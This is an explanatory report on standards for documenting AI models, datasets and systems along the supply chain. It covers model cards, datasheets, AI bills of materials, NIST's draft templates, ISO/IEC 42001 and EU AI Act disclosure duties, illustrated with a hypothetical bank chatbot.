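# Standards for documenting AI models, datasets and systems along the supply chain

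## What do the makers and users of AI need to tell one another?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence license or download a model that another company trained, or buy a product that contains one. They cannot observe what data the model learned from, how its maker tested it, or which uses the maker would advise against, yet they depend on these facts. Since about 2018, researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed forms on which makers can record these facts, and rules about who should receive them.

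The field uses "AI actor" to mean any person or organisation that designs, develops, supplies, deploys, tests or uses an AI system. A model is the trained architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the whole product built around the model, including filters, tools and interface. People often say "the model" when they mean the system. The difference matters because a filter or a line of instructions can change what reaches the customer while the model stays the same.

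### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot from a software firm to answer questions on its website about accounts, fees and mortgages. The firm took a language model from a large developer and fine-tuned it, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case transcripts of customer-service calls. It then added written instructions, a filter for forbidden topics and a link to the bank's price list.

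| AI actor | What it knows | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Original training data, test results before release, uses it advises against | How the model behaves with real customers, and what flaws turn up |
| Software firm | Which model version it took, the fine-tuning transcripts, the filter and instructions, its own tests | The developer's facts about data and limits; the bank's languages, customers and complaints |
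| Bank | Who its customers are, what they ask, which answers proved wrong | Enough from both companies to judge whether the chatbot suits its customers |

Suppose the developer found that its model makes many more mistakes in Polish than in English. If the software firm does not tell the bank, the bank will offer the chatbot to Polish-speaking customers and learn of the weakness when they complain about wrongly quoted fees. But passing on the developer's results unchanged can also mislead the bank. The developer tested the model before the fine-tuning, which can alter how a model behaves, including how reliably it refuses improper requests. Only the software firm can provide results for the model the bank uses, by testing again after the fine-tuning.

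If the transcripts contain callers' account details, the chatbot might repeat some of them. The bank cannot assess that risk unless the firm kept a record of where the transcripts came from and what it removed. Or suppose the developer announces that certain wording can trick one version of its model into ignoring instructions. Without a list of the chatbot's components, the bank can only ask the firm whether the chatbot contains that version and wait for an answer.

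Users also need to report problems back to the makers. The bank's staff notice that customers who phrase a request as a complaint receive promises of refunds that do not exist. The firm tightens its filter, but if nobody tells the developer, every other company that built on the same model keeps the flaw.

### How NIST ranked the problem

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the US Department of Commerce to plan the country's part in international work on AI standards. The result, from the department's standards agency, was NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), also known by its number, NIST AI 100-5. In it the agency sorted topics into three tiers by four criteria:

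- whether experts and other stakeholders had identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard;
- whether taking part globally would make the standard quicker, better, more relevant or more widely adopted;
- whether timely delivery would add much to its effect, for instance by giving later standards a foundation;
- whether the underlying science existed or was within reach.

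NIST applied these by judgement, without scores, and expected to revisit the results.

The top tier holds eight topics "urgently needed and ready for standardization", including terminology, testing methods, security and privacy, and plans for responding to incidents. The middle tier holds topics that need more scientific work first, such as measuring how much energy models use. The bottom tier holds topics that lack foundations, such as techniques for explaining why a system produced a given output.

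NIST put "Transparency among AI actors about system and data characteristics" in the top tier of topics for standardization. It wrote that deployers and users often need information from designers and developers about training data, performance test results, intended and unintended uses, and the software, data and model components in a system's supply chain. It named model cards, data cards and software bills of materials as ways to supply this information, and judged that researchers had studied both the needs and the tools well enough to lay the groundwork for a standard. NIST was more cautious about standard ways for deployers to report usage patterns, faults and security vulnerabilities back to developers, which it said "may also be helpful" but "would require further research before standardization". A topic could enter the top tier if only one part of it was mature, and here that part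 was the flow of information from makers to users.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the plan survived. That April, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) published a new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* with what they call minor editorial updates, and its abstract does not mention the order. The March 2026 slides of NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* still show the same tiers, with transparency between AI actors at the top. By then NIST had also begun drafting a standard on the public documentation of models and datasets.

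### Cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model. It has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The researchers mainly wanted results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as older women, because an average can hide failures that affect only a few people. The bank would want this breakdown for its Polish speakers. The researchers asked for less on training data, accepting that a company might treat it as proprietary. In that case, they wanted at least the basic distribution of groups within the data.

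One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" shows why each version of a model needs its own card. It covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The software firm's fine-tuned model needs its own card for the same reason.

A datasheet documents a dataset much as a model card documents a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow a dataset's life from motivation through composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses and distribution to maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. The firm would have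 to explain how it obtained the call transcripts, whether the callers consented, whether anyone could identify a caller, and what it cut out. *Datasheets for Datasets* is still the model for the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations should not register a training dataset without a datasheet.

The analogy with electronics is weaker than it looks, though. Gebru and colleagues point out that datasheets for electronic components complement international standards that specify the tests. Machine learning had no standard stress tests, as Mitchell and colleagues observed at the time, so datasheets for datasets adopted the format without the tests. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

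Data cards came out of two years of work at Google, described in *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022). The researchers wrote 22 cards with 12 teams and settled on a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. The cards are meant for readers they call agents, who decide how a dataset or system will be used, or review that decision, and may have no technical training. The bank's compliance officer is an agent in this sense, but the bank's customers are not, and the paper recommends other kinds of explanation for them. Readers in the studies also wanted to know about gaps, particularly whether the maker didn't know a missing fact or had withheld it as proprietary. An empty field doesn't show which, and the compliance officer would treat the two cases very differently.

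A system card covers the product as well as the model inside it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable's extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A card for the model alone would leave out that difference. System cards have also grown far beyond the two pages of 2018. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, by the count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic corrected the card two days after publishing it. Among other changes, it fixed the product name on several charts, so a bank that had saved the first copy would have had the wrong labels.

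### Bills of materials

Manufacturers have long used bills of materials, or parts lists, to track the components of physical goods. The software bill of materials (SBOM) dates from 2007, according to *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025). The two leading machine-readable formats are SPDX, which dates from 2010 and is now a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, a 2017 format from the security group OWASP. Companies tend to choose SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

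Neither format had a proper place for a model or a dataset at first. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SPDX community added one. In weekly open meetings, over 90 people considered 103 candidate fields, many from model cards and datasheets, and kept 36. They made only five fields compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, because they thought companies would not fill in a complete list. SPDX 3.0 came out with the new fields in April 2024. The group argues against using cards alone because a card describes a model in isolation, while a model is usually a small part of a much larger piece of software.

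OWASP had added its own machine-learning bill of materials in CycloneDX version 1.5. The format puts a whole model card inside the parts list. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model with an "ancestors" entry, which lists the name and version of its base model and links to that model's own card. With such an entry, the bank could check in minutes whether the developer's security warning applied to its chatbot.

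In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) arranged the entries in seven clusters, including separate ones for the system, its models and its datasets. The software firm would list the developer's model as the predecessor of its own and could name both companies as producers. It would also give a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the firm only uses the model over the internet and never has the file, it should list the hash as unknown. The group considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own but left it out.

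### Comparing two cards

The two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues have the same nine headings, but their results are hard to compare. The card for a detector of smiles in photographs gives four kinds of error rate by age and gender, at a stated decision threshold and with margins of uncertainty. The card for the toxicity classifier gives pinned AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds. A website owner cannot work out from this measure how often the classifier would flag a harmless comment at any particular threshold.

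Some of this follows from the task, since one model answers yes or no and the other gives a score, but the rest does not. The smile detector's makers say they trained it on a public collection of celebrity photographs, which anyone can inspect, and tested it on other pictures from the same collection. The toxicity classifier's training data are proprietary. Its makers describe the sources in a sentence or two, and they tested the model on artificial sentences. Both cards are complete under the template's rules.

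Cards from a single company can be just as awkward to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) warns in a footnote that the company had updated its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those on earlier Gemini cards. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the known limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots. But the known limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) contains only a reference to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, an older model. The reader has to open three documents and then decide how far limitations recorded for a general-purpose model apply to one that plans a robot's movements.

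NIST's view that these tools are well studied needs qualifying somewhat. Researchers had worked out in detail what deployers want to know, and the various forms cover much the same things. There was less evidence that the completed forms help their readers. When Pushkarna and co-authors asked 30 experienced colleagues for examples of excellent dataset documentation, none could offer one, though they had plenty of bad ones. Mitchell and co-authors wrote that a model card's value depends on its author's integrity, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

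### The missing route upstream

These forms do little to help the bank report its false refunds. A model card has a line for where to send questions or comments. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for a link to the producer's security.txt file, in which companies say how to report a security flaw. Both give the bank an address but no guidance on what to report.

NIST did not explain why this direction needs more research, but the example suggests some reasons. The bank's best evidence is its customers' conversations, which it may have no right to share. The software firm may not want to reveal its product's faults to a supplier that could become a competitor. And the developer of a popular model might receive thousands of reports, in different formats, about systems whose filters and instructions it has never seen. Work on a common format has started. NIST lists its staff as editors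 of ISO/IEC 25870, a planned international data schema for reporting AI incidents. Judging by its title, the schema would cover the refunds but probably not the ordinary patterns of use that NIST also had in mind in 2024.

### Standards, guidance and law

A documentary standard is a written standard, rather than a physical one such as a reference weight. NIST uses the definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under it, a standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can apply again and again, its authors must have reached consensus on the text, and a recognised body must have approved it. Model cards and datasheets did not meet this definition when they were first published, because no recognised body had approved them. SPDX met it in 2021, when it became ISO/IEC 5962, but its community did not add fields for AI until three years later. CycloneDX is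 a standard of another body, Ecma International. Other standards cover how a company manages AI as a whole, and the best known is ISO/IEC 42001.

Government guidance can be voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its minimum elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) recommends that organisations ask for a bill of materials when they buy software, including AI software. The bank would be wise to ask for one, but the software firm may decline. Guidance is quicker to produce than a standard, but the consensus behind it is less thorough.

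Laws are binding, as the EU's AI Act is for providers of certain models. Standards are voluntary by default, but they can gain legal weight when a law refers to them. In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, written by European standards bodies to support a particular law, is presumed to comply with that law. A contract can also make a standard binding between two companies. The bank could refuse to buy the chatbot unless the firm supplies documentation that conforms to a named standard, and the firm could demand the same of the developer, if it has the bargaining power and a precise enough standard exists.

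## What would voluntary standards require them to write down?

The best-known candidate for such a contract is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), and companies can already obtain certificates for it. It covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks an organisation uses to run part of its work, in this case developing or using AI. It is about the organisation and deals with a model only as one of the things the organisation manages.

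### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The standard obliges an organisation to keep "documented information". This includes its AI policy, its risk assessments, the results of its internal audits and anything else it judges that the management system needs. An annex then lists controls. The organisation decides which of them apply to it and must justify leaving any out. Several concern the facts that the bank, the software firm and the developer need from one another:

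- **Technical documentation:** the organisation works out what users, partners, regulators and other groups each need, and gives it to them in a suitable form.
- **Data provenance:** it defines a process for recording where its data came from, over the life of both the data and the system.
- **Information for users:** it determines what users of the system need to know and provides it.
- **Suppliers and customers:** it checks that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, divides responsibilities with the other parties, and takes its customers' needs into account.

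Another control calls for giving outsiders a way to report harm from the system. This is more relevant to the bank's problem with false refunds than anything on a model card.

These requirements let the organisation decide what its records contain. The software firm could meet the provenance control with a full datasheet for its call transcripts or with a few lines in a register, as long as it has defined a process and follows it. Auditors check that the management system exists and works within the scope named on the certificate, but they do not measure how many mistakes a chatbot makes in Polish. A buyer cannot use certificates to compare two models, because two developers could both be certified while only one gives customers results by language. Certification does make a supplier more likely to have records to consult when the bank asks a question.

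ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) addresses the bank's problem more directly. It is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system, and it explains what each element means and whom it serves. The bank and the firm could use it to agree on terminology for their contract, but it doesn't specify which information a maker has to disclose.

### NIST's two templates

The bank would have to turn to a draft to find actual fields to fill in. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), also known as NIST AI 300-1, provides one template for datasets and one for models. It is the first public version of what NIST calls a zero draft, a preliminary standard that the agency writes and then proposes to a standards body. Using it is voluntary, but a provider can validly claim to conform only if it does everything marked "shall". The word "should" marks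 a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission.

NIST calls a completed model card or similar record a documentation artifact. The top-level entries in a template are its root fields. The dataset template has seven and the model template has eight. A profile is a document that adapts a template to one kind of use, and the draft includes a default profile for each template.

| Root field | Dataset: base template | Dataset: default profile | Model: base template | Model: default profile |
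|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases, otherwise recommended | Optional | Required in some cases, otherwise recommended |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
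| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base template for models recommends that a provider describe its organisational practices, under governance, but oddly makes describing the training data and test results optional. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they made the base templates as flexible as possible because the templates have to serve every kind of model and organisation, and that they put the more demanding provisions into the profiles.

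### Testing the rules on a minimal card

A model card or datasheet conforms to the base template if it meets three rules:

- If the card includes a field, the provider must fill it with information that fits the field's description and guidance, and keep irrelevant information out of it.
- If the card contains information that fits a field, the field must be present and must hold that information or a reference to it.
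- Every required field must be present and filled.

Suppose the software firm publishes a card for its fine-tuned model that reads, in full, "BranchChat, version 2.1, released in March 2026". The card conforms, even though the bank learns almost nothing from it. It identifies the model, which is all the required field has to do, and it contains no irrelevant material or information outside its proper field.

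Now suppose the firm adds a sentence: "We fine-tuned it on customer-service calls, and it answered 94% of our test questions correctly." The card must then have a training field and an evaluation field, because it contains information that belongs in each. But one clause in each field is enough. The firm need not say how many calls it used, whether the callers consented, who wrote the test questions or how well the model performed in Polish.

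The rules therefore govern where information goes much more than how much a card must include. Fixed placement has some value, because if a conforming card has no training field, the bank knows the card contains nothing about training anywhere, and a program could search thousands of cards for the same entry. The bank still can't tell whether the firm lacks the information or is withholding it, a distinction that mattered to readers in Google's data card studies.

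Some familiar problems would remain. A field may just refer to another document, so the limitations section of the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, which only refers to an older model's card, would probably pass. The evaluation field can hold any evidence of quality and fitness for use, so two providers could fill it with measures as hard to compare as those on the two sample cards from 2018.

### What the default profile adds

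Anyone may write a profile, including a regulator, a trade association or a large customer. A profile can add fields, divide existing ones into subfields, and set conditions under which a field becomes compulsory. It may raise a root field from optional to recommended or required, but may never lower one. It can also specify information that providers must leave out of a field, so a profile will not always lead to more disclosure. A provider that claims conformity must say whether it means the base template or a particular profile, and the bank would need to check which one the claim covers.

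In the default profile for models, training and evaluation are only "recommended". A provider should normally fill in a recommended field, but can still claim to conform if it leaves one empty. To conform, the firm would have to add a short description of the model, a version number for the card and, if outsiders can use the model only on certain terms, the licence. It would also have to give a retirement date, if it has planned one, and any credits the licence requires. The card would grow from one line to perhaps five and could still omit training and testing.

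A firm that follows the recommendations would tell the bank much more. It would describe its evaluation methods, specify which steps were automatic and which people carried out, and give results on established benchmarks. It would also disclose limitations found in its tests that users might not guess. But results broken down by group are optional, although Mitchell and colleagues considered them the main purpose of a model card. Margins of uncertainty and evaluations by outside parties are also optional, as is "lineage", the entry for the earlier models from which a model derives. The G7's bill of materials, by contrast, has an entry for lineage.

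The default profile for datasets is stricter. The provider must describe what the dataset contains and how it was created, and disclose any personal information it knows the dataset contains. If the dataset has a defined purpose, the provider must report how it checked whether the data suits that purpose. The provider must also supply a risk analysis if there is public evidence that this dataset or a similar one has caused harm. When there is such evidence about a model, the risk analysis is only recommended.

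If the firm released its call transcripts as a dataset under this profile, it would have to disclose that callers' account details remained in them, if it knew this. But if the transcripts appear only as training data on a model's card, Amironesei and Dunietz allow the provider to relax the dataset requirements for information that it does not have or cannot reveal. The bank may therefore learn less about the transcripts, because it buys the chatbot and never sees them as a separate product.

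The model profile also shows signs of being a draft. Its entry on version information refers readers to fields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the conditions that make it compulsory, but 1.7.1 is a web address and 1.7.3 does not exist. NIST probably meant the entries for the model's version number and release date, but those are only recommended.

Buyers with enough influence could make up for much of this. Banks, for example, could jointly write a profile that requires lineage and results by language, and refuse to buy models that do not meet it. Amironesei and Dunietz also note that a certification scheme can require fields that a profile only recommends. How much suppliers must write down would then depend less on NIST's templates than on who writes the profiles and which customers demand them.

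### Why the draft leaves out whole systems

The topic NIST ranked as urgent in 2024 included the characteristics of systems, but NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) narrowed it to public documents about datasets and models. The agency reported substantial interest in documenting whole systems, but argued that this would raise many more issues, such as how several models interact and what each system is for. Researchers had studied these issues less, and organisations had less practice documenting them.

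The July 2026 draft defines the scope of model documentation narrowly. It excludes even guardrail classifiers, which screen a model's output for harmful content, although developers often supply them with the model. Amironesei and Dunietz see no principled basis for including one surrounding component and excluding the next, so the document would end up covering entire systems. They invited reviewers to suggest a better boundary.

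In the bank's case, the template therefore leaves out the firm's filter, its written instructions and the link to the price list, though any of them might cause a false promise of a refund. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would count as one model. A provider may add its own top-level fields, so it could voluntarily describe its filter, but the template sets no common way to do so.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, objected to this exclusion in its response to the outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by a civil-society project, the group argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. It had identified several research frameworks for documenting systems. It asked NIST to acknowledge that system-level documentation is important and to say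 clearly that it would be a focus of future work.

That was a modest request, and NIST has met part of it. The 2026 draft leaves system documentation to future work but gives no timetable or interim guidance. NIST has some reason for caution, because a standard needs agreement and the existing frameworks may not agree with one another. Its caution still seems somewhat excessive, since the G7 cybersecurity agencies had agreed two months earlier on entries for the system as well as for its models and datasets. A list of parts is much simpler than an account of how the parts behave together, but NIST could have started with one.

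Some of the group's smaller requests match the new draft. The group wanted NIST to distinguish datasets for pretraining (the first, general stage of training), fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default profile has entries for the stage at which a developer used each dataset. It pointed out that "robustness" can mean resistance to attack or steady performance under changed conditions, and the profile now covers both. It also wanted providers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, since a model can score well on questions it has already seen, but the profile has no separate entry for that.

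The draft's restriction to public documents may matter to the bank as much as its restriction to models. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documentation to contain less than a provider gives its customers, partners or regulators. A company about to sign a contract is asking for this fuller documentation, and the draft has no template for it.

### Usefulness against secrecy and security

The draft's guidance on writing documentation includes two qualities that can conflict. "Informativeness" means giving readers as much as they need. "Judiciousness" means including only what is useful to the public and fit for publication, which rules out private or proprietary information. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a model that processes personal information. A detailed account of the training data would help a prospective user, but some details might expose people in the data. Similarly,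 test results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker find its weak points.

Thorough documents are also long, so they take more work to write and keep current, and they may overwhelm readers. One system card runs to 319 pages. Suggested remedies are a clear structure that lets readers skip sections and separate versions for different audiences, though separate versions mean still more work for the provider. Documenting a model throughout its development gives better records than writing everything up at the end, but it takes more of an organisation's time.

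NIST tells organisations to decide on all of these according to their own context and objectives, so the party with the most reason to withhold a fact decides whether to publish it. Some of the conflict would disappear if the reader were a known customer. The firm could tell the bank in confidence which wording makes the chatbot ignore its instructions, even though publishing it would be unwise. The EU's Model Documentation Form takes this approach by specifying who may see each item.

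Business groups wanted stronger protection for secrets. In its letter on the outline, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the flexible template for models and asked for less prescriptive language. It recommended that NIST drop the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for training). All three remain in the 2026 draft, but no provider has to disclose them. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, also asked for protection of proprietary information, a tiered approach and compatibility with existing transparency efforts.

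The bank could manage without those three items, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to detailed records of training data affects it more. The Chamber warned that such records could breach licences and contracts, expose companies to lawsuits and compromise users' privacy, and it preferred transparency about the model. These are real constraints on naming every source, but weaker grounds for withholding a general description, such as that the firm used customer calls and removed account numbers. The default profile takes roughly this middle course, recommending that a provider that cannot disclose a dataset still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, so far as this is consistent with its objectives.

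All three groups commented on the outline, nine months before the full draft appeared. Public responses to the draft are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the changes have satisfied the groups.

### The route to an international standard

NIST announced the Zero Drafts project in March 2025. Dunietz's 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, report that people in the field had repeatedly told the agency that some standards were urgent and that the work required expertise from a much wider range of people. These needs conflict because wider consultation usually takes longer. NIST therefore consults before the formal process begins and then delivers a well-developed draft. It offered four topics and chose two, documentation and the testing of AI systems.

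The final text will go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards. INCITS/AI has to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 has to accept it. After that the members can change anything in it, including which fields are required. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects to contribute heavily but will be "just one voice among many", and that it does not plan to maintain its own version.

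Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST described the next revision as "possibly final", and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that the agency will submit the finished text to a standards body. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Formal work on the standard had not begun, more than two years after NIST called the topic urgent and ready for standardization.

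The final version may also use different terminology because of an executive order. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". If NIST follows the order, its text will name the technology differently from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which supplies several of the text's definitions.

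## What does EU law require model providers to disclose, and to whom?

NIST's templates are voluntary, but if the bank is in the European Union, the developer of the model inside its chatbot already has a legal duty to disclose. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems by other companies. As a rule of thumb, guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that a model trained only to transcribe speech can meet both criteria and still fall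 outside the rules because it cannot competently do a wide range of tasks.

The language model behind the chatbot would almost certainly count. Under the law, its developer is the provider, the software firm is a downstream provider because it builds the model into its own system, and the bank is a deployer.

### Article 53 and its annexes

The main duties are in Article 53. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires every provider to prepare:

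- a technical file on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, which the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these providers) and national authorities can request;
- information for downstream providers, good enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- a public and "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

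The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law.

Two annexes set the minimum contents. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the file for authorities to explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, the source and amount of the training data, how the provider looked for bias in it, and how much computation and energy the model used. *Annex XII*, as published by the European Commission, sets a shorter list for downstream providers: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its licence, its architecture and number of parameters, what a company needs to integrate it, and the type, provenance and curation of its data.

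Neither annex guarantees the software firm the developer's results for Polish. Article 53 requires the authorities' file to include evaluation results, but Annex XI lists them only for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that the most capable models could cause harm on a large scale. Annex XII does not mention test results. The firm would have to rely on the general requirement that it receive enough information to understand the model's limitations. Understanding those limitations seems to require test results, but the law does not explicitly require the developer to share them with the firm.

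Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical file or the downstream information if their licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that exempt providers must still publish a training summary. A firm that downloads an open model can test it as much as it likes, but it may learn less about how the provider filtered the data than a firm that licenses a closed model.

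The bank gets only the public summary. Article 53 requires the developer to inform the software firm, and whether the firm passes anything on to the bank depends largely on their contract.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers a form to fill in and a deadline for answering customers, neither of which is in Article 53. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* sets out the documentation commitments as three measures.

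Under Measure 1.1, signatories record everything listed in a Model Documentation Form by the time they put a model on the market. They may use the Form or another layout. They update the record when the facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Downstream providers are entitled only to the latest version, so the software firm should save every copy it receives. Otherwise it may struggle to prove what the developer had told it when it built the chatbot.

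Under Measure 1.2, signatories publish a contact address and give downstream providers the parts of the record intended for them. A downstream provider can also ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system or to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and at most 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Such a request is the software firm's best way to get the Polish results, but the firm has to know what to ask for, and the developer can still protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

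Measure 1.3 commits signatories to checking the quality of their records and protecting them from unintended changes. Under Article 78 of the Act, the companies and authorities that receive the information must keep it confidential and secure it against cyberattack.

The chapter also covers companies that modify someone else's model. If fine-tuning on the call transcripts makes the software firm the provider of a modified model, the firm's commitments cover only the modification, so it would have to document the transcripts but not the developer's original training data.

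### Who sees what on the Form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes beside each entry, which show whether the entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. These are some of the entries:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy; earlier models from which this one derives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
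| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Hardware, software and other means needed for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Types of data, categories of source, curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages the data cover | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the datasets | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
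| Checks for unlawful content and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office must request specific entries from the authorities' columns, either for itself or for a national authority, and may ask only for those strictly necessary to its task. Downstream providers receive the entries in their column from signatories without having to ask.

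The Form gives model size in wide ranges. One runs from 100 billion to 500 billion parameters, so the software firm could not tell from it whether a new version was three times as large as the old one. Annex XII requires the "number of parameters", so accepting a range means reading the law rather loosely.

More seriously for the bank, the developer describes the languages in its training data to the authorities but not to the software firm. A low share of Polish would have been a useful warning. The Form also has no entry for test results or known limitations. Under "intended uses", the provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, so the firm might never see the two together, although it does get the acceptable use policy.

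The Form requires signatories to name any general-purpose model from which their own model is derived, while NIST's default profile leaves lineage optional. But signatories do not have to give downstream providers the file hash that the G7 agencies want in a bill of materials.

The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing this information but does not require it. Some organisations, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, nevertheless published reports in the EU's format soon after the Code appeared. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that contributed to the drafting, wanted publication to be compulsory so that researchers, journalists and civil society could use the forms. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* also objects to the open text boxes, which allow sparse answers, and asks for specific criteria and a machine-readable format.

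### Do downstream providers get enough?

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that the required disclosures do not give enough information to companies that build hiring tools on general-purpose models. The Act classes these tools as high-risk and will require their makers to document them thoroughly. According to the paper, Annex XII gives these companies only high-level information, the fuller account in Annex XI goes only to authorities, and the Code mostly copies this division instead of filling the gaps. MLex's *EU's code for AI models insufficient for downstream compliance, experts warn* reports a similar view among other specialists.

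Annex XII has some entries that Annex XI lacks, such as the versions of software that work with the model, so the paper overstates the overlap when it calls Annex XII a strict subset. These entries help a company install a model but are little help in judging whether it is fit for a purpose.

The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that the draft Form withheld the model's architecture, data management practices and energy use from downstream providers. Under the final Form, downstream providers receive the data curation methods and a description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, but still not the energy use.

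The case for tiers rests on confidentiality. SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, supported model cards in its response to the AI Office's consultation on the Code, but warned that overly rigid requirements might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A popular model may have thousands of downstream providers, and confidentiality duties are much harder to enforce against them than against a few public authorities. Some of these providers compete with the developer and could learn a good deal from exact figures for data and computation.

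*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into checks that software can run, offers a different defence. Under its interpretation, a company that builds on a model does not normally owe anyone documentation of the model's original training data. The company may rely on what the provider supplies and pass that on, under the written agreement that Article 25(4) provides for. If so, many of the gaps on the Form do not breach the Act.

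Withholding dataset size, computation and energy use seems reasonable, since the bank could do without them. The case for withholding test results and the languages in the data is less convincing. A company that relies on its supplier's documents could still sell a chatbot that misquotes fees in Polish. Disclosing error rates by language would reveal few secrets, yet the Form oddly has no field for them or for any other measure of how well the model works. The right to request more information may make up for this, but only if developers interpret it generously.

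### The public training summary

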